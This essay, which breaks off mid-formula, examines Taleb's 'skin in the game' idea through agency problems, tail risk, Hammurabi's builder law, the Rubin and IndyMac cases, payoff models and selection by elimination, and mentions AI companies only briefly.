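# Skin in the game: can Taleb's test tell genuine institutions, and genuine AI safety commitments, from performed ones?

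## What does Taleb mean by skin in the game?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, uses "skin in the game" to mean that a decision-maker stands to suffer a real loss if the decision harms other people. Sharing in the gains is not enough. Taleb argues that a system stays robust only if the people who take its risks suffer when they are wrong, and he has applied the idea to builders, bankers, forecasters, economists and politicians who vote for wars. We can also ask what the people in charge of a regulator or an AI company would lose if their assurances turned out to be false.

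### Agency problems, tail risks and fat tails

An agency problem arises when one party decides and another bears the result. For example, a fund manager invests a client's savings, or a builder lays the foundations of someone else's house. The person who decides, whom economists call the agent, usually knows more than the person who bears the result, whom they call the principal. Economists had studied this problem for decades before Taleb took it up. Taleb and Sandis (2013) acknowledge this in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, but complain that the literature treated rare disasters as an afterthought.

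A tail risk is the risk of a rare outcome large enough to outweigh the ordinary ones. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a graph of probabilities. Tails matter more in some domains than in others. In his Econlib review of Taleb's 2018 book, Arnold Kling cites its comparison of bathtub drownings with terrorism. The number of Americans who drown in their bathtubs will practically never double from one year to the next, but a single attack could double the number killed by terrorists. Terrorism is therefore fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total effect. Taleb and Sandis define a fat-tailed domain as one where the largest of n observations stays of the same order as the sum of all n, even when n is large.

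A long calm record in such a domain is poor evidence of safety, because the event that will dominate the total may not have happened yet. Models help less than one would hope because, according to the same authors, small calibration errors can change the estimated probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in 50.

A fund manager and his client may be equally unable to work out the odds, but the manager knows which disasters won't hurt him, an advantage Taleb and Sandis mention only in a parenthesis. If he collects in good years and owes nothing in a bad one, he has a reason to prefer hidden risks. The paper's payoff model expresses this incentive mathematically.

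### From *Antifragile* to *Skin in the Game*

The idea grew out of *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb's book on things that gain from disorder. In it, Taleb objected to people becoming antifragile by keeping the benefits of volatility and passing the harm on to others. The book already contained a rule that forecasters should tell people what is in their portfolio and keep their opinions to themselves.

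In *Skin in the Game*, a short talk at Stanford, Taleb (2013) made the rule general, saying that nobody should put others at risk without being open to harm himself. His paper with the philosopher Constantine Sandis dates from October 2013, and the final version appeared in the *Review of Behavioral Economics* in January 2014 (Taleb and Sandis, 2014). The paper ends by deriving the rule from the principle of antifragility.

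*Skin in the game* (Taleb, 2018), the book that made the phrase famous, is much wider in scope. Eliason's reading notes, *Skin in the Game*, quote the opening, where Taleb lists four topics that he says cannot be disentangled: the reliability of knowledge, symmetry in human affairs, information sharing in transactions, and rationality in complex systems. In *Skin in the Game*, a talk at Google after the book came out, Taleb said he comes up with a different story every time he tries to explain it.

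### Why a bonus does not count

In business, an executive is usually said to have skin in the game if part of their pay depends on results. Taleb rejects this reading. At Stanford, he said he did not care about compensation at all, and that systems blow up when people face no disincentive. Taleb and Sandis point out that bankers and corporate managers receive bonuses for good performance but pay no "reverse bonuses" for bad performance.

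They describe such a manager as holding an option, meaning that he has more to gain than to lose from an uncertain outcome and so profits when outcomes vary more. A bonus makes this worse because it adds to the gain and leaves the loss at zero. Their example is the American stock market between 2000 and 2010. By some measures, investors lost up to two trillion dollars compared with holding cash or treasury bills, while managers collected more than 400 billion dollars in compensation. These figures are rough and do not establish that the managers caused the losses, but they do show that pay "on incentive" can stay positive through a decade in which investors do badly.

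Taleb and Sandis also require more of money managers than owning some of the product. Managers must have so much invested in their own funds that a bad event could leave them worse off overall, even after counting all the fees they have earned. An entrepreneur who has put his savings into a firm easily meets that standard, but most salaried executives don't.

### Hammurabi's rule for builders

Taleb's standard example is the law on builders in *The Code of Hammurabi*, which is nearly 3,800 years old. A builder earns two shekels of silver for each sar (a unit of area) of a finished house. If he builds it badly and it falls and kills the owner, the builder is put to death. If it kills the owner's son, the builder's son is put to death. If it kills a slave, the builder gives the owner a slave in return.

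Taleb and Sandis favor punishing the builder over relying on an inspector because the builder will always know more about the risks than the client, and can fool the inspector too. The foundation is the best place to cut corners, since nobody sees it. In the Stanford talk, Taleb qualifies this by saying that the builder may not know much about the risks, only more than the inspector does. A penalty for collapse makes the builder use that knowledge without anyone having to get it out of him.

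Taleb told the Google audience that Hammurabi's code was effectively the oldest surviving law, but Mesopotamia had earlier codes, as Macmillan's history textbook points out, and it is unclear how much practical force Hammurabi's had. Taleb and Sandis call the builder's law the best risk-management rule ever, but they argue from the builder's position and cite no record of how Babylonian houses fared. Taleb reads the law as making people own the risks they create, but the clause that punishes the builder's son doesn't fit that reading, because the son didn't build the house.

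Taleb's modern parallel is no better documented. He repeated, without figures, a reader's story from Brazil in which somebody reduced helicopter crashes by making engineers take a half-hour ride once a month, at random.

Taleb and Sandis say that damages can be "converted" into money, so the death penalty need not be taken literally. They borrow the argument from the Babylonian Talmud's discussion of "eye for eye". If a man who destroys an eye is already blind, a literal rule would let him blind others with impunity, so the rabbis concluded that the phrase must be figurative. Conversion also makes the rule workable where people specialise. A barber cannot cut his own hair, and the maker of a cancer drug should not take it unless he is ill. Such people need not face the same harm as their customers, as long as they face a penalty large enough to deter them.

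### The Bob Rubin trade

The modern counterpart is the banker Robert Rubin, who joined Citigroup in October 1999 after serving as Treasury Secretary under President Clinton. Silvester's *A forthright polemic on life and business* recounts from Taleb's 2018 book that Rubin received more than $120 million in the decade before the financial crisis, then blamed uncertainty when the bank failed and taxpayers had to rescue it. Taleb calls this the "Bob Rubin trade", in which the decision-maker keeps the gains from good years and someone else pays for the losses in a bad one.

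The pay figure is about right. *Robert Rubin Was Targeted for DOJ Investigation by Financial Crisis Commission* (Gandel, 2016) cites a Bloomberg Businessweek count of $126 million over nearly ten years. American Banker's *Rubin Resigning from Citi After Tumultuous Term* puts the total at $115 million, excluding stock options. Euromoney's *Citigroup* gives an average of $16.5 million a year, or between $130 million and $150 million over eight or nine years. Much of the money came early. CNNfn's *Citigroup pays Rubin $21M* (2000), citing company filings, reports that Rubin received more than $21 million for his first four months and was due nearly $50 million over the next two years.

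Rubin did give up some pay. According to Sellers (2008), in *Bob Rubin*, he got no bonus for 2007 because Citigroup's results were too poor for its executive bonus plan to pay anyone, and he declined a retention award. That probably left him with a salary of $1 million and some perks, down from $17.3 million the year before. But this reduction did not take back any of what Citigroup had already paid him.

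Taleb oversimplifies who paid for the losses. He told the Google audience that they had paid, directly or indirectly, along with yoga instructors and teachers of Spanish grammar. Shareholders certainly paid, since Citigroup lost more than $100 billion of market value in the year to August 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. turns a $12-billion profit on Citigroup bailout* (2010) puts the low point of the share price at $1.02, in March 2009. The government put in $45 billion and guaranteed part of the losses on a pool of assets worth about $301 billion. The U.S. Treasury's *Taxpayers Receive $10.5 Billion in Proceeds Today from Final Sale* reports that the government recovered the whole $45 billion and made a profit of about $12 billion.

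So taxpayers carried the risk of a very large loss on Citigroup but did not suffer one, leaving aside what the wider crisis cost them. Taleb's complaint still holds in that weaker form, and the bailout's official auditors made much the same one. SIGTARP's *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011) concluded that the rescue had encouraged risky behaviour by insulating risk takers from the consequences of failure, and that nobody would know its ultimate cost until the next crisis.

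Rubin's own defence, that he had not seen the danger, raises a different difficulty. *Power Point* (Sellers, 2009) quotes his resignation letter, in which he regretted that he and many others in the industry had not recognised how extreme things could become. Deseret News' *Rubin is challenged on role in Citi's risk taking* reports that he later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission he had not known about $43 billion of high-risk mortgage securities on the bank's books until September 2007. He said a board member depends on the traders to tell him. The commission's chairman replied that Rubin, who headed the board's executive committee, was not an ordinary board member.

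If Rubin is right about what he knew, penalizing him alone would have missed the people who did know, and by Hammurabi's logic the penalty would belong with the trading desk. The commission voted six to nil to refer Rubin to the Justice Department because it was suspicious about what Citigroup told investors that autumn. Gandel reports that no government action followed.

### Three effects of exposure

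Taleb credits exposure to loss with three different effects, and he tends to run them together.

Skin in the game acts as a deterrent. A builder who may die if the house falls will dig better foundations. Economists already knew about this effect, which works only on someone who can see the danger and is tempted to hide it.

Skin in the game also removes people who take bad risks. A reckless driver eventually crashes and stops endangering others, even if he never understood the risk. Taleb and Sandis consider this filter the part that economists had overlooked. In a footnote they distinguish the "crooks of randomness", whom exposure stops in the short term, from people fooled by randomness, whom it forces out only in the long term. Unlike deterrence, which can prevent the first disaster, removal begins after somebody has failed, and often after somebody else has been hurt.

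Finally, exposure reveals whether people mean what they say. *Nassim Taleb explains the power of "skin in the game"* (The Economist, 2018) quotes Taleb's advice to ignore what people say and watch how far they put their necks on the line. A forecaster who has bet his savings on a forecast probably believes it. In the Google talk, Taleb compares this to the peacock's tail, a burden that only a fit bird can carry, and to an acrobat, whom nobody would pay to watch if he wore a parachute. This effect doesn't require a disaster, but the exposure must be visible and, unlike with the other two effects, it must be chosen. The engineer whose employer orders him into the helicopter may well take more care over the repairs, but the other passengers can infer little from his presence about what he believes.

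A person can also risk a loss that does not depend on whether their opinion is right. The Economist's reviewer objects that Taleb, unlike the people of Benghazi, had no skin in the game when he condemned the intervention in Libya. Taleb says that he names his opponents in print so that they can sue him. That is a risk and may well be a sign of sincerity, but a libel suit would not penalize him for being wrong about Libya.

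### The silver rule

Taleb also makes a moral claim. He prefers the "silver rule", do not do to others what you would not want them to do to you, to the golden rule of treating others as you would like to be treated. He finds the golden rule intrusive, since his liking for raw Lebanese meat is no reason to serve it to anyone else. He also writes, in a passage quoted in Econlib's review, that people know more clearly what is bad than what is good.

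Taleb and Sandis treat this symmetry as a constraint that any moral theory should respect. They think it is wrong to expose others to great risk while accepting responsibility only if nothing goes wrong. Someone could agree that this is unfair and still doubt that exposing decision-makers to the risk makes houses or banks safer.

### How strong the claim is

Taleb and Sandis propose a rule of thumb that anyone whose action might harm others should be exposed to some damage, regardless of context. They call it "certainly necessary" and "perhaps not sufficient", so a disaster among people who had everything to lose would not refute them. They also concede, citing research on overconfident chief executives, that some people take more risk because they are heavily invested. It would count against them if a field stayed safe from hidden tail risks even though its decision-makers had nothing at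 stake.

Such a field would be hard to find, because they also count reputation as skin in the game. A surgeon whose mistakes are visible, for example, loses future earnings. They add that reputation fails as a check when the gains outweigh it, when the culprit can shift the blame, or when the harm cannot easily be traced to him. Rubin faced criticism after the crisis, yet by 2016 he was co-chairman of the Council on Foreign Relations and, in Gandel's description, an elder statesman of Wall Street and Washington.

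If reputation counts, almost everyone has something to lose, so a test that required only some damage would pass nearly anyone with a career to protect. The test therefore depends on how much a person must stand to lose, and Taleb is imprecise about this. Taleb told the Stanford audience that someone who loses clients' money should face the same risk as the clients, and a minute later that some disincentive would be enough. The paper requires "some damage" in general and the possibility of a net loss for fund managers.

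Taleb and Sandis argue that people can apply the rule without a government to enforce it. A customer can say "I buy your goods if you use them", and a listener can ignore any forecaster who has no money on the forecast. They point to the ancient sea law known as the Lex Rhodia, under which everyone with a stake in a voyage shared the losses. But their best-known examples rely on state power. Hammurabi was a king, and it would take a law to enact the proposal they endorse from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, that those who vote for a war should subject themselves or their kin to the draft. A private bargain also protects only people who can refuse it, such as a fund manager's client, so it does not help the neighbour of a badly built tower. Where nobody can make decision-makers bear the risk, Taleb and Sandis advise changing the system so that errors do less damage, mainly by moving decisions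 to smaller and more local bodies.

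## Why do hidden risks grow when decision-makers do not pay for errors?

Taleb and Sandis support their rule with a small mathematical model of an agent's pay. In each period, such as a quarter or a year, the agent's principal makes either a gain or a loss. The agent receives a fixed share of every gain and pays nothing towards a loss, but he is dismissed after the first loss. These terms determine which risks he would prefer to take with the principal's money.

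### The agent's expected pay

Let F be the chance that a period brings a gain, E the average size of a gain when there is one, and γ (gamma) the agent's share. The agent gets paid in the first period with chance F. He gets paid in the second only if both periods go well, which has chance F², and in the third with chance F³. The number of paydays he can expect is therefore F + F² + F³ and so on, which adds up to F/(1 − F) over a long career. His expected pay is about

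γ × E × F/(1 − F).

A loss ends the agent's income whether it costs the principal a dollar or a fortune, so he cares how often losses occur, not how large they are. He will accept a worse average result for the principal if the damage comes as a rare, very large loss. Statisticians call this pattern negatively skewed. In *A strategy for hedge funds and dangerous drivers*, Kay (2003) called it a "Taleb distribution" and compared it with the habits of French drivers who take risks on blind mountain bends and avoid an accident on most days.

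Two invented strategies show how strong the effect can be. The agent's share is 10%.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (chance) | 3 (60%) | 1 (99%) |
| Loss (chance) | 2 (40%) | 150 (1%) |
| Principal's average result per period | +1.0 | −0.51 |
| Agent's expected pay if he pays nothing for the loss | 0.45 | 9.9 |
| Agent's expected pay if he pays 10% of the loss | +0.25 | −5.1 |

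Strategy A makes money for the principal and strategy B loses it, but B is worth 22 times as much to the agent. He can expect 99 paydays from B and only 1.5 from A, though each payday from A is three times as large. His total expected pay from B is 9.9, and it would be the same if B's loss were 15,000 instead of 150.

Once the agent has to pay 10% of the final loss, his preference reverses, assuming he can pay the 15 he would owe under B. His expected pay is now 10% of the principal's average result per period, times the number of periods he expects to last. This is positive only if the principal's average result is positive, so he no longer has a reason to choose a strategy that loses money on average.

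However, this does not make him choose the best strategy. If B's loss were 89, B would earn the principal an average of 0.10 per period, a tenth of what A earns. The agent would still prefer B because it keeps him in his job longer, so he expects to earn 1.0 from B and 0.25 from A.

### Why a good record hides the danger

A principal who knew these averages would never choose B. But she sees only results, and in 99 of 100 periods B's result is better than its true average.

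Taleb and Sandis show the same effect with a Pareto distribution turned upside down, in which small losses are common and enormous ones are rare. The exponent sets how quickly larger losses become rarer, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. They use 1.15, the value behind the "eighty-twenty" rule. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the average loss is about 7.7, because a few huge losses raise it. The chance of a loss worse than average is (0.15/1.15)^1.15, or 9.6%, so about 90% of observations are better than the mean. (The paper's formula omits the final power and would give 87%, but its stated figure of more than 90% is correct.) For the lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, they put the share of better-than-average observations at 69% or 84%, depending on the spread.

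Suppose a firm collects 5 each period in return for bearing these Pareto losses. It will profit in 84% of periods but lose 2.7 per period on average.

A longer record improves estimates of rare risks only slowly. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, estimates that it takes perhaps 3,000 days of data to establish the frequency of an event that happens once every 1,000 days. For an event that happens once every 5,000 days, it takes 15,000 days or more, at least 41 years. He mentions a friend who bought a package of subprime loans with borrowed money because "30 years of history" showed the trade was safe.

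The surviving records are also a biased sample. Taleb (2008) points out in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* that firms that suffered a catastrophe have often dropped out of the data, so the survivors' results overstate the average and understate the risk. Suppose 100 agents follow strategy A and 100 follow B. After ten periods, about 90 of the B agents will still have their jobs, but probably at most one of the A agents will. Anyone hiring from among the survivors would hire a B agent, even if none of the agents had meant to hide anything.

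Foster and Young (2007) had already shown in *The Hedge Fund Game* how easily someone could do this on purpose. Their fictional manager, Oz, raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by ten percentage points. He sells about 111 bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year. Each bet costs the buyer $100,000 and pays $1 million if the event happens. Oz puts all the money into Treasury bills yielding 4%. There is a 90% chance that he owes the buyers nothing and the fund grows by about 15.5%. If the event does happen, he pays out $111 million and his investors are left with about $4.5 million.

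Oz has no skill, yet he has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash. At the usual hedge-fund fees, 2% of assets plus 20% of returns above the benchmark, he can expect to earn more than $19 million in that time. A manager who fakes a smaller extra return, 3% a year, is harder to catch and has a 74% chance of lasting ten years.

Taleb has used this argument in his own defence. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues challenged him and his co-authors to disclose the performance of their tail-hedging strategies, which profit from sudden jumps in the market. Taleb and his co-authors replied in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) that nobody should read a trader's results like a soccer score, because the results may conceal tail risks. Oz's results did conceal such a risk, but a tail hedger's results tend to mislead in the opposite direction, with many small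 losses before a rare large gain. Taleb had earlier advised forecasters to tell people what is in their portfolios. That is a better test than past results, since Oz's holdings would have revealed his risk at once.

### How success enlarges the eventual loss

So far the agent has managed a fixed amount of money. In practice, people who do well attract more money and promotions, so Taleb and Sandis let the agent's exposure grow at a rate r each period until the loss comes. They then calculate a multiplier for his expected pay over 20 periods. The table gives their figures for an agent with a 90% chance of a gain each period, next to a recalculation.

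| Growth rate r | Multiplier in the paper | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.47 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.59 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 86.53 | 62.4 |
| 0.3 | 445.59 | 271.7 |

The two columns differ because the paper's formula counts every good period at the exposure reached when the loss arrives, which makes its figures too high when exposure is growing. The formula also leaves out agents who get through all 20 periods without a loss, which makes its figures too low. In both columns, the agent gains a great deal from growing exposure.

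These multipliers describe the agent's pay, not the principal's loss. Suppose strategy B fails in the 20th period. With constant exposure, the principal has gained 19 and loses 150. If exposure has grown at a rate of 0.1, she has gained about 60 and loses about 1,100. Her loss is about eight times her earlier gains in the first case and more than 18 times in the second, because her exposure is largest when the strategy fails.

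Taleb and Sandis's real example is IndyMac, a Californian savings bank that failed in July 2008. The official inquiry, Treasury OIG's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009), describes a business built on making or buying mortgages and selling them to investors. IndyMac often lent without checking the borrower's income or assets. In 2006 it made a profit of 3% on adjustable-rate mortgages, compared with 0.9% on conventional loans sold to the government-sponsored mortgage companies. Its annual lending grew from about $10 billion in 2000 to $90 billion in 2006, and its assets grew from nearly $5 billion to over $30 billion by early 2008. On the scale used in the table, its assets grew by roughly 0.25 a year.

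When investors stopped buying in late 2007, IndyMac was left with $10.7 billion of loans it could not sell. Its failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion, a figure that matches the unsold loans only by coincidence. That was more than twice the bank's total assets in mid-2000, so the same business could not have done as much damage if it had failed in its first year.

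IndyMac's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, took growth and profit as evidence of capable management. It gave the bank the second-best overall rating on a five-point scale at every full examination from 2001 to 2007. IndyMac's senior managers had begun to see as early as 2004 that property values were likely to fall, yet the bank's reserves against bad loans kept shrinking until 2007 as a share of its lending.

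The case is good evidence that profits can reassure a supervisor while the potential loss grows. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because Treasury OIG lists the bank's strategy, lending standards and funding as the main causes and does not include managers' pay among them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that the first loss ends the agent's career. Without it, the agent would earn an average of 0.18 per period from A and 0.099 from B, so he would choose A. He would still have a reason to gamble, because a strategy with equal chances of gaining 10 or losing 12 would pay him an average of 0.5 per period while costing the principal an average of 1. An agent who does not pay for losses ignores their size in either case, but the threat of dismissal makes him want them to be rare. A principal who fires people for every small loss may therefore encourage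 strategies that lose rarely but heavily.

Dismissal may also be less final than the model requires. Foster and Young note that Oz can close his fund after a crash and start another under a new name the next year.

The formula also assumes an unrealistically long career, with time to collect 99 annual bonuses. Over 20 periods, B is worth 1.8 to the agent instead of 9.9, but that is still four times as much as A. He also has an 82% chance of retiring before the loss arrives, in which case his successor would take the blame.

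Taleb and Sandis treat each period as independent of the others, but mortgage losses are not independent, because a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once. This gives agents another reason to take the same risks as their competitors. Taleb and Sandis say in a footnote that fund managers cluster together so that a loss looks like an "industry event". IndyMac's supervisors similarly blamed the collapse of the housing and mortgage markets. The inspectors agreed that this had played a part, but they considered the bank's strategy fundamentally flawed.

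The agent in the model does not care about his reputation. Caring about it could make him more careful if he feared how people would judge him after a disaster, but he would also have to impress them before one. *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* presents a model in which fund managers, especially impatient ones, give up good investments and take hidden tail risk to look more skilled than they are. In the model in *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (2015), star funds use their status to charge investors more and expose them to tail risk. Both results are theoretical, but they count against relying on reputation as a penalty when nobody can see the risk until it materialises.

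Finally, the principal sees only results, but IndyMac's supervisor could see much more. It had up to 40 examiners on a single examination, and they identified many of the problems. The bank's own auditors reported weaknesses in 2005 in the division that bought loans in bulk, but the supervisor did not examine it until 2007. Anyone who judged IndyMac by its profits would have missed its risks, but a supervisor who acted on what was in the loan files could have limited the damage without changing anybody's pay.

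### What contract theory already said

Contract theory is the branch of economics that deals with agency problems. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers an agent whose effort the principal cannot observe and whose results depend partly on luck. Paying the agent entirely by results would encourage effort, but it would also expose him to risks he dislikes, so he would want compensation. The best contract is therefore a compromise that raises or lowers his pay according to how strongly the result suggests that he did or did not make the effort.

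Holmstrom points out in a footnote that if some results are possible only when the agent has been careless, the principal can attach a terrible penalty to them, because a careful agent will never suffer it. By this reasoning, Hammurabi's death penalty for the builder of a collapsed house would work well if well-built houses never fell down. If an earthquake can bring down a good house too, careful builders also face execution, and they will charge more or find other work. Taleb and Sandis's model leaves out this effect, since their agent cares only about his average pay.

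Holmstrom's theory also treats luck differently. In his example, a repairman's machine can break because of a part he doesn't control, and he should earn more if an inspection shows that part failed. Taleb and Sandis are suspicious of such excuses and say bad luck is no defence when someone could reasonably have foreseen it. The two positions are compatible in principle, but Taleb and Sandis's is safer when only the agent knows which part failed.

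A penalty also doesn't always have to grow with the damage. Holmstrom shows that the best insurance policy charges the agent the same amount for any accident if his care affects only the chance of an accident, not its size, and the insurer is indifferent to risk. This result doesn't cover Strategy B, because there the agent chooses the size of the loss as well as its frequency. A fixed fine of 0.2 would match his 10% share of A's loss, but he would still expect 9.7 from B.

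Holmström's best-known result is that any information about the agent's behaviour is worth including in his contract if it reveals something that outcomes do not. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists consider this the most robust finding in the field. The principle supports looking at what the agent holds as well as what he earns. Holmström suggests saving money by investigating only after a bad outcome, which is sensible for ordinary shirking but useless against B, where the first bad outcome is the disaster. His other suggestion, checking at random, would suit hidden tail risks better. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance to a broader view in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial incentives.

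Taleb and Sandis acknowledge that Holmstrom studied a similar problem, but his basic model assumes that both sides agree on the odds, which Taleb and Sandis think nobody can calculate in a fat-tailed domain. Their formula has an advantage here, because an agent who bears none of the losses will prefer B without knowing how large they might be.

The proposed remedy does depend on that knowledge. An agent who has to pay 10% of B's loss, but believes the loss would be only 50, expects to earn 4.9 and will choose B in good faith. He will switch to A only if he thinks the loss would exceed 96.5. So making him pay deters him less when the danger is as hard to see as Taleb and Sandis say it is.

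They also overstate how far economists had neglected rare disasters. Besides Foster and Young's work, *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) had studied an agent whose unseen effort makes large, infrequent losses less likely. In its best contract, the agent is paid only after a long period without a loss, and his pay stops as soon as one occurs. That encourages effort, but an agent who could choose B could also easily go a long time without losses. Similarly, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) found that neither delayed bonuses nor clawbacks, which take back pay already awarded, prevent managers from gaming their fees unless investors can also see their positions and strategies.

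Foster and Young's 2007 paper shows why penalties may not keep bad managers out. Suppose every manager must deposit 100, which he forfeits if his fund crashes. A skilled manager who can reliably earn an extra 3% a year could invest the 100 himself and make an extra 34 over ten years, so he will run the fund only if the fees exceed 34. An unskilled manager who copies Oz has a 74% chance of collecting the same fees and a 26% chance of losing his deposit, so he also breaks even when the fees are 34. Any contract that attracts the skilled manager therefore attracts the unskilled one too, unless he especially dislikes gambling.

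This is consistent with the reversal between A and B. Strategy B loses money on average, so an agent who shares its losses avoids it. Oz sells his bets at a fair price and loses nothing on average before fees, so a penalty gives him much less reason to avoid selling them.

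## How can a system learn when its members do not?

A penalty cannot deter someone who does not see the danger, but it can put him out of business. Taleb's argument about selection rests on this second effect. In a passage from his 2018 book that Econlib quotes, he writes that people learn rather little from their own or other people's mistakes, and that the system learns instead because people prone to a certain kind of mistake drop out.

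### Drivers, pilots and the absorbing state

Besides the reckless driver, Taleb's talk at Google used the example of incompetent pilots, who die along with their passengers. The drivers and pilots who remain are better on average than those who started, even if none of them has improved. By contrast, he said, the people who called for the Iraq war suffered no consequences and are still around to call for another war.

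Taleb and Sandis write that skin in the game creates an "absorbing state" for the agent and not just for the principal. In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. A gambler who has lost all his money is in one because he cannot place another bet. When a fund collapses, its investors may be in the same position, but a manager who owes nothing can, like Oz, open another fund. If his own fortune was in the first fund, the collapse stops him too.

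### What selection needs

The economist Armen Alchian had made a similar argument about firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he objected to economists' usual assumption that firms maximise their profits. He argued that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain, because every choice has a range of possible results. He showed that economists could often do without this assumption.

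Suppose thousands of drivers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. Before long, everyone still moving will be on that road. These drivers were lucky, though an onlooker might call them wise. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict the traffic without knowing how anyone chose a route.

Alchian applied this to wages. Even if every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. The average firm will therefore come to use less labour, even though no firm has changed its methods.

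*One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that evolutionary and mainstream economists both claim Alchian's paper as their own, and that mainstream economists use it to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. But Alchian argued only that survivors make some profit and do better than their actual competitors. He compared them to the winner of a race in which everybody loafs.

For elimination to improve a population in the way Taleb describes, several conditions have to hold:

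- The members differ in the trait that matters. If every bank holds the same mortgages, none will be left to show a better way.
- Failure depends on that trait. A war that closes good and bad restaurants alike teaches nothing about cooking.
- Newcomers resemble the survivors, because they descend from them or copy them.
- There are many members, and they fail independently of one another.
- There is enough time for the danger to show itself.
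- The failures are small enough for the whole to survive them.

In Taleb's example of drivers, newcomers do little to copy the survivors. Suppose 10% of new drivers are reckless, and that each year 5% of reckless drivers and 1% of careful ones leave the road for good. The reckless share of all drivers will settle at about 2%. That is a large improvement, but the share falls no further because new drivers keep arriving with the same mix of reckless and careful. Further progress requires newcomers to learn from the survivors.

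Firms have the same difficulty, according to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. They vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they cannot copy themselves almost perfectly, as a bacterium does. A division that a company spins off may be quite unlike its parent. Gwern thinks this is why the best-run companies do not take over one industry after another, and why large differences in efficiency persist.

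Alchian was more hopeful. He thought imitation does for firms what heredity does for animals, and that imperfect imitators sometimes stumble on something better. But a firm can copy only what it can see, such as a rival's usual markup. If the rival's success comes from an unseen habit of caution, or from a hidden risk that has not yet caused losses, imitators may copy the wrong thing.

### Slow elimination as a check on faster learning

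Learning by elimination is also very slow. Gwern points out that bankruptcy gives a company one bit of information, yes or no, about millions or billions of decisions. It does not reveal whether the fault lay with the accountant, the research budget or the choice of city. Companies therefore rely on faster signals, such as daily user counts, which are more informative but may have little to do with profit. Gwern argues that the two kinds of learning complement each other, because bankruptcy eventually removes companies that followed misleading signals.

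In his clearest example, DeepMind researchers trained a population of 30 AI agents to play a capture-the-flag video game in teams. Within each game, the agents learned from points, which came often enough to be useful. But an agent could collect many points and still lose, so after each set of matches the researchers replaced weak agents with altered copies of winning ones. Each agent had its own version of what counted as a reward, so replacing agents also changed the points system. The method worked well partly because software, unlike a company, can be copied exactly.

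Gwern sees physical pain as a similar check on human planning. People who cannot feel it injure themselves badly, often through small things like moving a joint the wrong way for years. He retells the leprosy doctor Paul Brand's account of gloves and socks meant to warn such patients of heat and pressure. The patients ignored the warnings, and when the designers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again. A banker who can negotiate his way out of a penalty can avoid correction in much the same way.

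### How the rule of elimination decides who survives

What a population learns depends on what counts as failure. The two invented strategies from the payoff example show this. A loses small amounts often, while B loses 150 once in 100 periods. In the table, the first rule removes an agent at his first loss. The second gives him a capital of 50 and removes him only when that runs out.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
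|---|---|---|
| Still in business after 20 periods, dismissal at first loss | 0.004% | 82% |
| Still in business after 20 periods, capital of 50 | 100% | 82% |
| Chance of eventual ruin, capital of 50 | about 1 in 20 million | certain |

Dismissal at the first loss leaves mostly users of B. The capital rule eventually leaves mostly users of A, because A makes money on average and B loses it. But it removes B's users no faster than dismissal does. Under either rule, 82% of them survive 20 periods and 37% remain after 100. An observer who looked after 20 periods would see that the capital rule had kept A's users, and might conclude that B was only slightly riskier.

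Taleb told the Google audience that a system needs a high bankruptcy rate. He was pleased that large American companies now last only 10 to 12 years in the S&P 500 share index, by his estimate, compared with 50 or 60 when he was a student. But companies also leave the index when they are bought, so these figures don't measure bankruptcy alone. A high failure rate is useful only if the right firms fail, and under the first rule in the table, users of the better strategy fail at a very high rate. AI companies could have the same problem, since they may be more likely to fail by running out of money than by causing harm.

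### Luck among the survivors

If 10,000 people each flip a coin five times, about 313 will get five heads. Anyone who met only those 313 might think they had a talent for it.

Selection can work well and still leave mostly lucky people. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 are skilled and win 80% of the time, while the others win half the time. After five rounds, about 33 skilled players and 309 unskilled ones will have won every time. Selection has raised the share of skilled players from 1% to almost 10%, but a client who hired one of the survivors for their perfect record would probably be disappointed, because about nine in ten have no skill.

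Long survival does not prove merit either. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses his lead. Alchian says that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. (The true averages are nearer 80 and 8.) So he thought nobody could infer anything from a firm's having survived a hundred years without knowing how many firms had started and how large and risky their commitments had been.

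He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful. Taleb's fat-tailed domains are very uncertain in this sense. He most wants elimination to replace prediction in these domains, but they are also where we can learn least about a survivor's judgement from his record.

### The Lindy effect

Taleb nevertheless thinks that long survival is informative. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer life ahead of them the older they are. Taleb told the Google audience that out-of-work actors discovered it at Lindy's, a New York restaurant. They noticed that a play that had run for 200 days could be expected to run for another 200, and one that had run for 1,000 days for another 1,000.

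The mathematics uses the Pareto distribution again, this time for lifetimes. Suppose the chance of lasting beyond age t falls in proportion to 1/t^α. Among the things that reach age t, the average age at death is αt/(α − 1). Subtracting the age already reached gives

expected remaining life = t/(α − 1),
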